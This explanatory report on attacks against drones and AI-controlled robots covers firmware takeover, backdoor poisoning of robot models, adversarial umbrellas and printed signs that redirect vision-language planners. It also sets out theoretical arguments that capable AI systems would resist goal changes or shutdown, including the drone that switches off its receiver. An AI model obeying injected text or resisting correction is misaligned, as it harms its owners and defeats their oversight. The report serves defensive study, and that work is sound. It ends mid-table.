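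Makris said that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2 and had ignored his attempts to warn them. The BBC's *Police test robot dog for potential UK rollout* reported that the force ran a three-month trial of a £24,000 robot dog. Police Professional's *Nottinghamshire Police firearms officers trial 'revolutionary' robot dog* said that firearms instructors planned to use it in training for armed sieges, hostage negotiations and building searches. No attack on the police robot has come to light, but in a real siege, an intruder who controlled it might watch its camera feed or make it block a doorway.

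Strong encryption in one part of a robot is little evidence that the rest is secure. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) gave the G1 a B+ and praised an encryption layer tied to each robot's hardware, which withstood more than 500 attempts to work out how it transformed data. A second layer used a fixed key, which the researchers recovered. The G1 was also vulnerable to Makris and Finisterre's attack, which did not need to break the stronger layer.

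Unitree stopped answering the two researchers in July 2025 but announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes. In 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found a new way into the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a second, secret key on Unitree's servers now protected each robot's key. But the servers would unlock a robot's key for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot.

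Unitree fixed the servers by 6 August, but flaws in the robot's own software needed more time to fix. Laflamme demonstrated the takeover on two robots in one room, so his tests are weak evidence of how far an infection would spread in a warehouse. He warned that an intruder could disable the robot's collision detection or replace its AI models, which would be serious in a machine weighing about 40 kg.

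### Checking software before it runs

Secure start-up defends against tampered firmware. It begins with a small program in memory that nobody can rewrite. This program checks the maker's signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the autopilot. If somebody has altered the firmware, its signature no longer matches and the drone does not run it.

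Signed updates apply the same check to new software. The maker normally signs each update with a private key, which can stay on a well-guarded computer at the factory. Each drone holds a public key that can check a signature but not create one. This is much safer than the shared key in MAVLink message signing, because an intruder who takes a drone apart learns nothing that would help forge an update.

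The computer that the maker uses to sign updates is therefore a target. An intruder who steals the private key, or inserts malicious code before the maker signs, can produce an update that every drone will accept. Old updates are also a risk, because their signatures are still valid even if they contain flaws that the maker has since fixed. To keep an intruder from reinstalling one, the drone can store a version number that only goes up and refuse any update with a lower one.

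Neither check would have stopped the first stage of the Unitree attacks, in which the intruder sent unexpected data to genuine software that was already running. Secure start-up might have blocked the hidden start-up program that Makris described, if the robot also checked the part of its storage that held the program.

Separating a drone's systems limits what an intruder can do after getting in. A designer can put the camera, the Wi-Fi and the flight controls on different computers, or in closed-off compartments of one computer, and allow only a few kinds of message between them. A compromised camera could then send false pictures but could not rewrite the autopilot's software. The messages that the design must allow are still a weak point. If the mission computer can send new waypoints to the autopilot, an intruder who controls that computer can send them too.

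### What DARPA's HACMS programme achieved

The best evidence that a drone can withstand this kind of attack comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme's engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA then had professional attackers try to break in.

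*Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) reports that the attackers spent six weeks in the summer of 2015 trying to take over the Little Bird helicopter. They started with access to one part of its computer system, more than a real intruder could expect to have, but failed to reach the flight controls. According to Hartnett, when the project began they could have taken over the helicopter almost as easily as they could break into a home Wi-Fi network.

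*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a later flight test of the system in Arizona. Malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer while the helicopter flew its course. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

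Little Bird's compartments rested on seL4, a kernel whose developers had formally verified it. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which decides what memory and devices each program may use. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Testing cannot do this, because there are too many inputs. A message of only 13 bytes, the length of a MAVLink signature block, can take

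2¹⁰⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³¹

different values. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 640 trillion years.

Six weeks of failed attacks would be modest evidence on their own, since another team with more time might have found a way in. The proof makes the result more convincing because it rules out whole classes of programming error in the kernel, including errors nobody has thought to look for.

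However, the proof holds only if the hardware works as described and the specification defines the right behaviour. It covered the kernel, but much of the helicopter's other software was unproven, which is why the attackers could take over some subsystems. The proof also doesn't show that a satellite signal is genuine or that an operator's computer is free of malware. If a compromised ground station sent Little Bird a properly signed order to fly to the wrong place, the helicopter would fly there even if its software were flawless.

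The other obstacle is the labour a proof requires. The original proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years for roughly 9,000 lines of code. Other projects can reuse the kernel without repeating that work, but they cannot prove a whole modern autopilot with so little effort.

### AI that finds software flaws

Unproven software may become easier to attack as AI models get better at finding and exploiting flaws. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May the institute reported further rapid progress on its cyber tests. These results do not directly measure drone security, because the April test used office-style computers with nobody defending them. An attack on a flying drone may involve specialised hardware,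 a radio link and only a few minutes within range. The results are more relevant to ground stations and update servers, which are often ordinary computers on ordinary networks.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

Tampering with a trained model may not be visible in any line of code. Some robots now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out an instruction correctly.

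To plant a backdoor, an intruder adds a few demonstrations that are wrong in a consistent way. The instruction might be "put the bowl on the plate", but a blue cup is also in view, and the recorded movements put the cup on the plate. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

total error = error on ordinary examples + error on poisoned examples.

The model makes both parts small by learning to move the bowl when there is no blue cup and to move the cup when there is one. The intruder does all this before the mission, and it takes effect mid-mission, when the trigger comes into the camera's view.

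Two studies have tried this on real robots. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an object and a particular phrase together as the trigger. Their robot arm's ordinary task was to put a blue cup on a plate, and the trigger was meant to make it move a piece of fried chicken instead. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only an object as the trigger and left the instruction unchanged. For each of four tasks on a robot arm, they mixed two poisoned demonstrations with 200 ordinary ones.

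| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the demonstrations | 4% | 1% |
| Intruder's task completed in simulation | 58.4%, average of three models | 78.2%, average of four models |
| Ordinary tasks completed in simulation, no trigger | About 75% | About 87% |
| Real robot | Franka arm | AgileX PiPER arm |
| Intruder's task completed on the real robot | 50% | 57.5% (46 of 80) |
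| Ordinary tasks completed on the real robot, no trigger | 60% | 60% (48 of 80) |

The two teams attacked different sets of models, so their simulated results are not a fair comparison of the methods. When Huang and colleagues directly compared their method with earlier ones at 1% poisoning, theirs averaged 78.2% and the best earlier one 15.5%.

The trigger was much better at stopping the robot from doing its ordinary task than at making it do the intruder's. In the trials on the PiPER arm, it made 72 of 80 ordinary tasks fail, but the robot completed the intruder's task only 46 times. Similarly, in the GPS spoofing tests, crashing a drone was much easier than steering it.

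An owner would struggle to notice the backdoor from the robot's everyday work. The PiPER arm completed 50 of its 80 tasks without poisoning and 48 with the backdoor but no trigger in view, a difference that could easily be chance. To reliably detect a true drop from 62.5% to 60%, by the usual statistical standards, an owner would need roughly 6,000 trials of each version. Most owners would not have a clean version to test against.

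Attempts to remove the backdoor did not work well. Huang and colleagues gave one poisoned model further training on clean examples, and the intruder's success rate fell from 86.4% to 73.4%. Blurring the camera images had a similar effect. In both cases the model also got worse at its ordinary tasks, so part of the fall probably came from the robot performing worse in general. Li and colleagues stopped their attack completely by adding protective text to every instruction, but the robot then failed all its ordinary tasks.

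The newer attack is harder than its 1% poisoning rate suggests, because Huang and colleagues controlled the whole training process. They used the model to design the trigger's surface pattern, size and position, and they trained the ordinary and poisoned behaviours partly separately. In one simulated setting, the attack succeeded 86.4% of the time with the designed trigger and 20.4% with a plain one. With the designed trigger but conventional shared training, the rate was 68.8%. A contractor who trains the model for the owner would have all the access required, but a stranger who slipped two bad recordings into a public collection would probably succeed much less often.

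Both studies used robot arms moving small objects on a table, so their percentages are not estimates of success rates against drones. Through a camera 640 pixels wide with a 70° field of view, a cup 10 cm across would cover less than half a pixel from 100 m away, so a trigger for a drone at that distance might have to be as large as a vehicle or a painted roof. Wind, changing light and movement would also make the trigger harder to recognise. But flying robots are trained in much the same way, so drones that learn from demonstrations probably share the basic weakness.

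Signed updates do not help if the maker signs a model that already contains the backdoor, though they would stop somebody from swapping the model later, as Laflamme warned an intruder could do on the G1. To guard against poisoning during training, the owner has to know where the demonstrations came from and who trained the model. A geofence enforced by separate software would still keep a backdoored drone inside its permitted area, but would not stop it from flying to the wrong roof there.

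## Can something placed in front of the camera redirect a drone?

It can. Researchers have drawn consumer drones towards a patterned umbrella and have used printed signs to change the decisions of AI models that choose where a machine goes. These attacks worked on unmodified software and required only an object in the camera's view, whereas the backdoored models in the previous section require an intruder to tamper with their training.

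The umbrella's pattern makes a drone misjudge how far away a person is, but the drone keeps following that person as ordered. A sign can change the task itself, because a planner that reads it may take the words for an instruction. A better distance sensor would protect a drone from the umbrella but not from the sign, which the planner has read correctly.

### How an umbrella draws a drone closer

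Many drones can follow a person by camera. The user selects the person on the screen, and the software stores that picture, looks for the best match in every new frame and draws a box around it. The drone turns and climbs to keep the box in the middle of the frame. In the most common design, the drone can't measure distance directly, so it moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size.

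Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, found a way to exploit this. A person who notices the drone opens an umbrella, points it at the camera and hides behind it. The printed pattern makes the tracking software draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. A smaller box normally means that the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer until the box is back to its original size. It stops at

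final distance = starting distance × (height of the boxed part ÷ height of the person).

If the drone starts 12 m away and the boxed part is half as tall as the person, the drone stops at 6 m. The arithmetic is the same as in the first section's example of a drone with a false position reading. The stored target, a box of a certain size, has not changed, but the measurement is wrong.

Bringing the drone from 12 m to within 0.5 m, close enough to hit with the umbrella, is harder. The boxed part would have to be 1/24 of the person's height, or about 7 cm, which is very small for a camera 12 m away. The umbrella's pattern is therefore designed to work in stages. As the drone approaches and its camera picks up more detail, the software draws its box around a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella.

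Suppose the person is 100 pixels tall in the picture at 12 m, so the drone flies forward whenever the box is smaller than 100 pixels:

| True distance | Whole person | Box, if the boxed part is always half the person's height | Box, with an ideal staged pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 100 pixels | 50 pixels | 50 pixels |
| 6 m | 200 pixels | 100 pixels | 50 pixels |
| 3 m | 400 pixels | 200 pixels | 50 pixels |
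| 1 m | 1,200 pixels | 600 pixels | 50 pixels |

The drone stops at 6 m with the ordinary pattern, but with the staged one it flies into the umbrella because the box never reaches 100 pixels.

### Tests on three consumer drones

The researchers, at the University of California, Irvine, spent about a year on outdoor experiments, according to the news report *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026). They began with four tracking programs whose inner workings they knew. The paper's headline success rate of 100% comes from this stage, in which an experimenter carried the drone forward, rather than flying it, until the box regained its original size. This shows roughly where a drone would stop, but it doesn't account for wind, momentum or the autopilot.

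The crash results from this stage are the most convincing. The staged patterns brought the drone within 0.5 m in every trial, and the ordinary patterns never did. The 100% rate for getting within 9 m, the range of a net gun, is less convincing because the drone started 6 to 12 m away and was sometimes already in range.

The team then flew three drones whose software it did not know, ten times each:

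| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

The Mini 4 Pro never crashed, but the researchers caught one with a net gun in a demonstration. A recording of its controller's screen showed the tracking box shrink to a small part of the umbrella while the drone descended and flew forward, which supports their explanation. They suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack a tracking check that the Mini 4 Pro has.

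With only ten flights, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, and it was not a staged one. Its pattern looked something like a standing person, which may be why it worked on unfamiliar software. The staged patterns were more powerful in the laboratory but seem to have been fitted too closely to the programs the team had designed them for.

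### What the umbrella means for the police

Xie and colleagues write that US police departments already use drones that track people by camera. A suspect who caught one could take it apart to look for further weaknesses. But the researchers tested consumer models, which usually track from within 20 m. Tests on recorded video suggested the pattern might work at 30 or 40 m, which would still not reach a police drone flying higher up. A pilot watching the screen could also switch off the tracking and fly by hand.

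Bystanders would probably not raise the alarm. In a US survey of 200 people, 78.6% saw nothing abnormal about an umbrella on a dry day, and only 5.9% found this pattern suspicious.

The umbrella could also help someone being followed by a stalker's drone, since a captured drone may contain evidence of who was flying it. The researchers also mention using it against armed drones, but it would be a poor defence because it would draw the explosives closer.

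Software that looks for inconsistencies in the picture offered little protection. One program, PercepGuard, raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases with the original patterns, but in only 2.8% after the researchers adapted them to evade it. Another, VOGUES, raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases with the adapted patterns and 66.3% with an ordinary umbrella, so an operator could learn very little from its alarm. These tests used recorded video and tracking programs that the researchers knew in detail. A rangefinder would be a more direct defence because it measures distance without relying on the picture, so the drone could use it to keep a set minimum distance.

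The umbrella does not change the drone's goal, judging by what the drone does once true data return. When the person closes the umbrella, the software should find the whole person again. The box around the person will then be too large, so the drone will back away to its original distance, unless somebody has already caught it.

### Why a planner can mistake a sign for an order

A language model receives its orders and its view of the scene in much the same form, as the first section noted. Software splits the operator's task into short pieces of text and converts each piece into a list of numbers. In a vision-language model, another network converts the camera picture into lists of the same kind. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the process with a formula that amounts to

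output = L(V(picture), T(task)).

T converts the task, V converts the picture, and the language model L processes both together. The structure of L does not prevent it from treating something in the picture as an order. Developers can mark which text came from the operator and train the model to give it priority, but this priority is a learned tendency that can fail in situations the training examples did not cover.

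*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) measured how well this learned boundary holds. In a simulated kitchen, a robot's task was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The researchers added an order to break a mug and an egg, either to the task or to the list of things the robot had observed. When they worded it as a bare order, the robot deviated in four of five runs if the order was in the task but in only one of five if it was among the observations, so the model was making some distinction between the two.

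The distinction between observations and task disappeared when the researchers gave the order a plausible reason, disguising it as a kitchen notice that the mug and egg were contaminated. The robot broke 7 of 10 objects when the notice was among its observations and 6 of 10 when it was in the task.

An attacker must persuade the model and also get it to produce a command that the robot can carry out, as Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*. A planner that can only choose between the left roof and the right roof cannot send the drone to another city, whatever is written on a sign. The kitchen robot often failed in this way. When it saw a notice saying that the fridge was leaking and that it should use the bin instead, it usually used neither. Stopping the robot was easier than redirecting it, as with false satellite signals and backdoors.

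### Signs for a landing drone, a search drone and a car

Burbano and colleagues designed printed signs for three systems in which a vision-language model makes a decision. One drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, and the researchers used a sign to label the dangerous roof as safe. Another drone had to find a particular police department's patrol car, and they put the department's name on a civilian car. A self-driving car had to choose its next move at places where a mistake could cause a collision, and the signs for it carried instructions to go ahead or turn.

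The attacker in this study knows the task and the standing instructions that the designers gave the model, and can test signs on the same model beforehand, but cannot touch the machine or break into its software. The researchers call this a black-box attack because the attacker cannot see the model's internal workings. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues use "black-box" only for an attacker with no inside knowledge, and would probably class this one as "grey-box". A stranger with a handwritten sign would know much less and would probably succeed less often.

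To design each sign, the researchers had a language model suggest short phrases, tried these on the target and then searched for effective colours. Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing test with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate was 6.3% for a poor phrase in well-chosen colours, 25.5% for the suggested phrases in plain colours and 72.8% for a good phrase in well-chosen colours.

The paper's introduction gives best success rates of 95.5% for the search drone, 81.8% for the car and 72.8% for the landing drone. The detailed results for the search drone are slightly lower, at 92.0% with GPT-4o and 92.5% with InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. These figures come from the pictures that the researchers used to design the signs. The first three rows below give the results on new pictures, which are a fairer test. The last two come from a small robotic vehicle with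 another vehicle blocking its way:

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing drone | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Search drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Self-driving car | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

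Each figure is the share of answers that matched the one the attacker wanted. The "no sign" columns matter because InternVL2.5 often made the dangerous choice without any attack. It chose the crowded roof 21.9% of the time with no sign, so the sign added only about 30 percentage points.

The robotic vehicle is the only physical machine in the study, and its success rates are based on the model's answers to photographs taken from the vehicle's position, not on collisions. The landing drone also flew complete approaches in a simulator, where the sign diverted it to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs, while without the sign it always chose the safe roof.

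A pattern with no words was much less effective. The researchers put one on the roof and tested it on another model, LLaVA. It succeeded 10% of the time when it filled 5.5% of the picture, and reached 40% only when it filled 64%, which would be impractical on a real roof. In other trials, the car also followed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by understand.

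### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024, as does GPT-4o mini, which Nagaraja and colleagues used in their August 2026 study. These results therefore cannot show how a planner built on a 2026 model would behave.

These results suggest that a more capable model is not automatically safer. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than InternVL2.5 when there was no sign but more when there was one. Burbano and colleagues say it was more vulnerable because it reads better. A newer model may read a distant or badly lit sign more accurately. It would be safer only if its developers had also made it better at judging what the sign should be allowed to influence.

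### Did the machines obey, or were they misinformed?

Burbano and colleagues call their method "command hijacking", but only the driving signs looked like commands. If a claim that a roof is safe were true, the owner might want the drone to take it into account. An order to turn left can't be true or false, so the only question is whether its writer had the right to give it.

The search drone was still trying to find the patrol car, but a false label made it follow the wrong vehicle. Similarly, in the demonstration described in the first section, Luo moved a "follow me" drone by falsifying the position of its owner's phone. Checking who sent the search drone's orders would not have helped, because they were genuine. The drone needed another way to recognise the car, such as its number plate.

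The landing drone was also misinformed, but its goal was still to land safely. GPT-4o's written explanation was that one roof looked empty but had nothing to show that it was safe, while the other had a clear sign that it was. The model gave a printed claim more weight than the obstacles in the picture.

The driving tests come closer to showing a model obeying a sign, but even these results are ambiguous. With a sign on the obstacle ahead, GPT-4o's output noted that the robotic vehicle might hit something, but still directed it to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. In another test, its stated reason for a left turn into the path of pedestrians was that it was following the traffic signal. A car is supposed to follow some written orders from strangers, including road signs and boards held up by construction workers. A drone has less need to do so, and its designer could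 more easily prevent the planner from taking any instructions from camera images.

The kitchen notice combined a false claim, that the mug and egg were contaminated, with an order based on it. The robot then did something outside its task, which makes this the clearest example here of an injected goal.

### How an order spreads through a team of robots

Nagaraja and colleagues also tested teams of two and three robots, named Alice, Bob and Charlie. One language model received every robot's observations in a single request, with Alice's first, and chose the next action for all of them.

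When the contamination notice appeared only in Alice's observations, Bob still helped carry out the order in all five runs. The model assigned most of the breaking to Bob and kept Alice working on the fridge. Someone investigating the broken mug would naturally suspect Bob, although the false notice had come in through Alice. In three of the five runs, the team also finished its proper task, so a supervisor who checked only the fridge would have noticed nothing wrong.

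The spread went in only one direction. When Bob alone had the notice, Alice never joined in. In the team of three, a notice to Alice affected Bob and Charlie in three of five runs each, and a notice to Charlie affected nobody else. The researchers attribute this to the model choosing Alice's action before it reaches Bob's notice. This is doubtful, because the model receives the whole request before it writes any action. It may instead tend to give extra jobs to robots further down the list. When Alice and Bob both had the notice, Bob still did most of the breaking.

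The researchers then changed the design so that the model chose each robot's action in a separate request, with only that robot's observations. In a new set of runs with the notice given to Alice, Bob joined in three times out of five with the shared request and never with separate ones. That difference could be chance, but Bob and Charlie also did not join in during five runs with a team of three. Separate requests did not protect a robot that received the notice itself. Alice still followed it, and Bob did too when both robots received it.

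The robots still shared a memory, which left another way in. The researchers tried 11 more versions of the notice without getting Bob to break anything. In the twelfth, they claimed that the egg was contaminating the food Bob was carrying, so that breaking it would seem to be part of his task. The claim entered the shared memory in all five runs, and Bob's written reasoning mentioned it in four. He broke the egg in one of the five runs, 13 steps after the team had put the food away. While Bob still had work to do, his original task outweighed the planted claim, so the researchers suggest ending a run as soon as the task is complete. A drone could likewise fly home as soon as its mission is done instead of waiting in the air.

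These results come from one simulated kitchen, mostly with five runs per condition. The researchers also inserted the notice directly as text. A real robot would have to read it through a camera and would sometimes fail, so they regard their success rates as an upper limit.

### When the sign leaves the view

Whether an injected order persists depends on how the planner stores its conclusions. A plan written all at once would keep the order (see the first section), but a planner that looks at each picture afresh and keeps no record should return to its old task.

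Even with this planner, a sign can have a lasting effect. If the planner responds to the sign by choosing a roof and passing its location to the autopilot, the autopilot stores that location as the new destination. It will keep flying there after the sign has disappeared, unless the planner checks its decision again.

A planner with a memory may retain the sign's claim after the sign is out of view. The kitchen trials come closest to showing this, because Bob acted on a claim that was in the shared memory but never among his own observations. However, Nagaraja and colleagues varied who received the notice and its wording, not how long it stayed in view, so Alice may have kept renewing the claim in the memory. A better experiment would remove the notice halfway through and check whether the robots still broke the egg.

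Whenever a robot working alone started to follow the basic contamination notice, it later resumed its task, but usually only after it had finished breaking things, so its return to work is not good evidence that the order had faded. When the researchers disguised the order as an urgent message from the system, the robot resumed its task in only 20% of the runs in which it had deviated. In the team with separate requests, Alice sometimes never went back to work, even with the basic notice.

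A robot may also return to its task too late to complete it. In another set of trials, the robot had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge. In 19 of 20 runs, it broke the mug before trying to put it away and could then no longer complete the task.

Burbano and colleagues note that an attacker who uses a removable display can take the message away afterwards. Investigators would then need the drone's pictures from the moment of the decision and a record of what the planner wrote to its memory.

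### Planners in police and military service

The evidence about signs comes from research systems. The landing and search drones operated in simulated cities, and the kitchen robots existed only in software. Burbano and colleagues describe a criminal who holds up a sign to stop a police drone from chasing a getaway car, but only as an illustration. They argue that the risk is practical because several commercial controllers let owners use off-the-shelf models to control a drone. This shows that somebody could build such a police drone, but not how many police forces or armies use one.

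Police already use camera tracking, so the umbrella is a more immediate concern than the sign. Some military drones also recognise targets by camera. If the software that Kairišs described in long-range Ukrainian drones only compares shapes, a written order would not affect it, but a decoy that looked like an oil tank might.

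## How can a drone tell its owner's change of mission from an intruder's?

A drone cannot tell an owner's change of mission from an intruder's by the content of the order, because both can order it to fly to the same field. It needs proof of who made the change and a rule about which changes that person may make. The planners described in the previous section, which followed printed signs, had no such check.

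A drone that ignores all orders after take-off is safe from forged ones, but nobody can recall it. Suppose the police send a drone after a car and then learn that they have the wrong number plate. They need the drone to accept a change, but an intruder may be able to exploit whatever lets it do so. A check on new orders can therefore fail by accepting an intruder's change or by refusing the owner's. A stricter check usually blocks more forged orders but also more genuine ones.

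### Why a capable system might refuse both

Some AI theorists expect very capable systems to resist every change of goal, including their owner's, which is the opposite fault from a planner that accepts changes too easily. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems would protect their goals from modification. He called this tendency a drive, meaning only that it will be present unless designers counteract it.

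Such a system picks the action that it predicts will best serve its present goal. If somebody gives it a different goal, its later actions will serve that one instead, so the change scores badly against the present goal. This argument doesn't depend on emotion or a survival instinct. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), based on the paper, describes a malicious "arsonist" who gives a book-loving system the goal of burning books. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the example of a chess robot that somebody tries to change so that it also plays checkers. The robot would resist because the change would make it play less chess.

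Most owners would want the system to resist the arsonist but let them add checkers. The system's calculation treats both changes alike because it has no term for who is making them.

Omohundro allows that a system might accept a new goal if it expected something worse otherwise, such as a permanent shutdown, and that a defeated military system would give up part of its original goal rather than be destroyed. Threats would be a poor basis for security, though, because an intruder who could make a credible one would have the same bargaining power as the owner.

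### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked in *Corrigibility* whether anyone could build a powerful system with no incentive to resist correction. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also not deceive them, and should repair a broken safety measure or at least report it.

Researchers have studied a simple version of the problem, a system with a shutdown button. The system should do its job until somebody presses the button, then stop. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and any other system it builds should obey shutdown commands too. A designer might give the system one score for doing its job and another for shutting down when told to, but the scores are hard to balance.

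An imaginary drone shows why. It scores 10 points for a completed delivery and c points for shutting down on command, and there is a 50% chance that its owner will order a shutdown. The drone can leave its receiver on, switch it off at a cost of 1 point, or fly so erratically that the owner is certain to shut it down. The expected scores are:

receiver on = ½ × 10 + ½ × c

receiver off = 10 − 1 = 9

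erratic flight = c

| Points for shutting down (c) | Receiver on | Receiver off | Erratic flight | Best-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 | Receiver off |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | Receiver on |
| 12 | 11 | 9 | 12 | Erratic flight |

The drone leaves its receiver on and flies normally only if c is between 8 and 10. If the penalty for switching off the receiver were 0.1 points instead of 1, c would have to be between 9.8 and 10. The value of the job can also change during a mission, so a score that was safe at take-off may not stay safe.

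Soares and colleagues examined a method that keeps adjusting the shutdown score so that the system expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the button. This removes the simple incentive to block the button, but the method has other faults. For example, the system would not give up even a little of its score to make sure that machines it builds will also shut down.

The system might also press its own button. In the paper's example, the system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the adjustment makes the system value every plan as if the button will stay unpressed. If the system builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The system therefore values this plan at 10 points and builds the arm.

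Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (February 2026), Nayebi claimed the first complete formal solution, for a mathematical game in which a person can switch off an assistant. The design keeps five scores separate and weights them so that deferring to the person and keeping the switch working always outweigh the task. Nayebi says this is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

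The same paper proves that no test can decide for every possible hacked agent whether it will ever break these rules, but checks over a limited number of steps are still possible. With secure start-up, a drone's maker doesn't have to predict what altered software will do, because the drone won't run it.

### An autopilot does not defend its mission plan

These arguments do not apply to the autopilots in today's drones. An autopilot replaces its old waypoint with a new one without calculating whether the change would serve the old one. Soares and colleagues say it is straightforward to make simple systems shut down at the press of a button. The problem arises only when a system can consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating its programmers.

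An autopilot without authentication has the opposite fault, because it accepts correction from anybody. Solving the theorists' problem would not remove this fault, because their model assumes that only the programmers press the shutdown button, so the system never has to check who pressed it. A perfectly corrigible drone that could not tell its owner from an intruder would shut down for either.

The case is less clear for language-model planners, since they can at least describe a wide range of options. But the planners in the previous section's kitchen and landing trials were too easily influenced, and none of those trials showed a planner resisting its owner's change of task.

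According to *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023), a story spread online in 2023 that a US Air Force colonel had reportedly described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone got around its training and killed its handler. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said no such simulation had taken place and called it a "hypothetical thought experiment".

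As a thought experiment, the story is similar to the example of the drone with the switched-off receiver, except that this drone is armed. If a drone scored points only for completed strikes and its handler could cancel them, getting rid of the handler would raise its expected score. The story is a warning against scoring a drone that way, but it is not evidence of how any real drone has behaved, and it does not involve an intruder.

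### Keeping authority outside the planner

Engineers can avoid relying on the planner's judgement by letting other software decide what the machine may do. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) describe such a system for robots run by language models. They assume that an attacker may control the planner completely, so the planner can propose actions but not approve them.

The operator first makes a request in ordinary language. Software turns it into a structured mission that names the robot, lists the permitted actions, objects and places, and sets numerical limits and an expiry time. A language model may help fill in these details, but the operator has to confirm them. If the request is "bring the package to the office", the software must find out which package and which office before anybody signs the mission.

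The operator signs the mission with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with a public key, the same arrangement that protects software updates. The signed mission also contains one robot's identity and a single-use number, so other robots should reject it, and so should the same robot after finishing the job.

During the mission, the software labels each piece of information with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera or the planner. The label determines what the information may change, but does not show whether it is true. A trusted sensor may update the drone's position, and the camera may report that a door is closed, but only a newly signed mission can change the destination.

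The software puts each action that the planner proposes into a standard form, with its object, destination and other details in separate fields. If an important field is missing or ambiguous, the software rejects the action or asks for clarification instead of guessing. The action then has to pass two independent gates:

execute = authorisation gate accepts AND safety gate accepts

The authorisation gate compares the action with the signed mission, and every condition has to match. The safety gate checks for physical danger, such as a collision or excessive speed. Keeping them separate matters because an action can be safe and still not be what the operator asked for.

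### A notice at the nurse station

The paper gives the example of a hospital robot whose signed mission is to carry a package of medicine from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use the public corridor but may not enter private offices or record video. On the way, it reads a printed notice through its camera that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats this as a new instruction and plans a safe route to 103.

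The table shows how the gates would treat this plan and three others. The last row, with a person in the way, is an added illustration:

| Proposed action | Source of the destination | Authorisation gate | Safety gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to 101 | Signed mission | Accepts | Accepts | Robot continues |
| Deliver to 103 | Notice seen by the camera | Rejects | Would accept | Robot stops or asks the operator |
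| Deliver to 103 | New mission signed by the operator | Accepts | Accepts | Robot goes to 103 |
| Deliver to 101 with a person in the way | Signed mission | Accepts | Rejects | Robot does not move forward |

The second and third rows describe the same movement, and only the source of the destination differs. The robot does not have to judge whether the notice is genuine, because the operator can confirm that Station 101 is closed and sign a new mission. This check delays the delivery when the notice is genuine, but it prevents a false notice from redirecting the medicine.

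A drone could use the same arrangement. The gate would sit between the planner and the autopilot and reject any waypoint outside the signed area, no matter how the planner chose it.

### What the trials found

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested the gates without a language model. They wrote 11 unauthorised but physically safe actions and seven legitimate ones. A safety gate alone let all 11 unauthorised actions through. With both gates, the system blocked all 11 and accepted the seven legitimate ones.

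They then ran 240 trials with two language models as planners. In each trial, they tried to change the mission with text disguised as a camera reading, a speech transcript or a printed note. Half the trials used prepared wording, and in the other half a second copy of the model rewrote the text after receiving the planner's reply.

| Planner | Injected text | Planner followed it | Gate rejected the action |
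|---|---|---|---|
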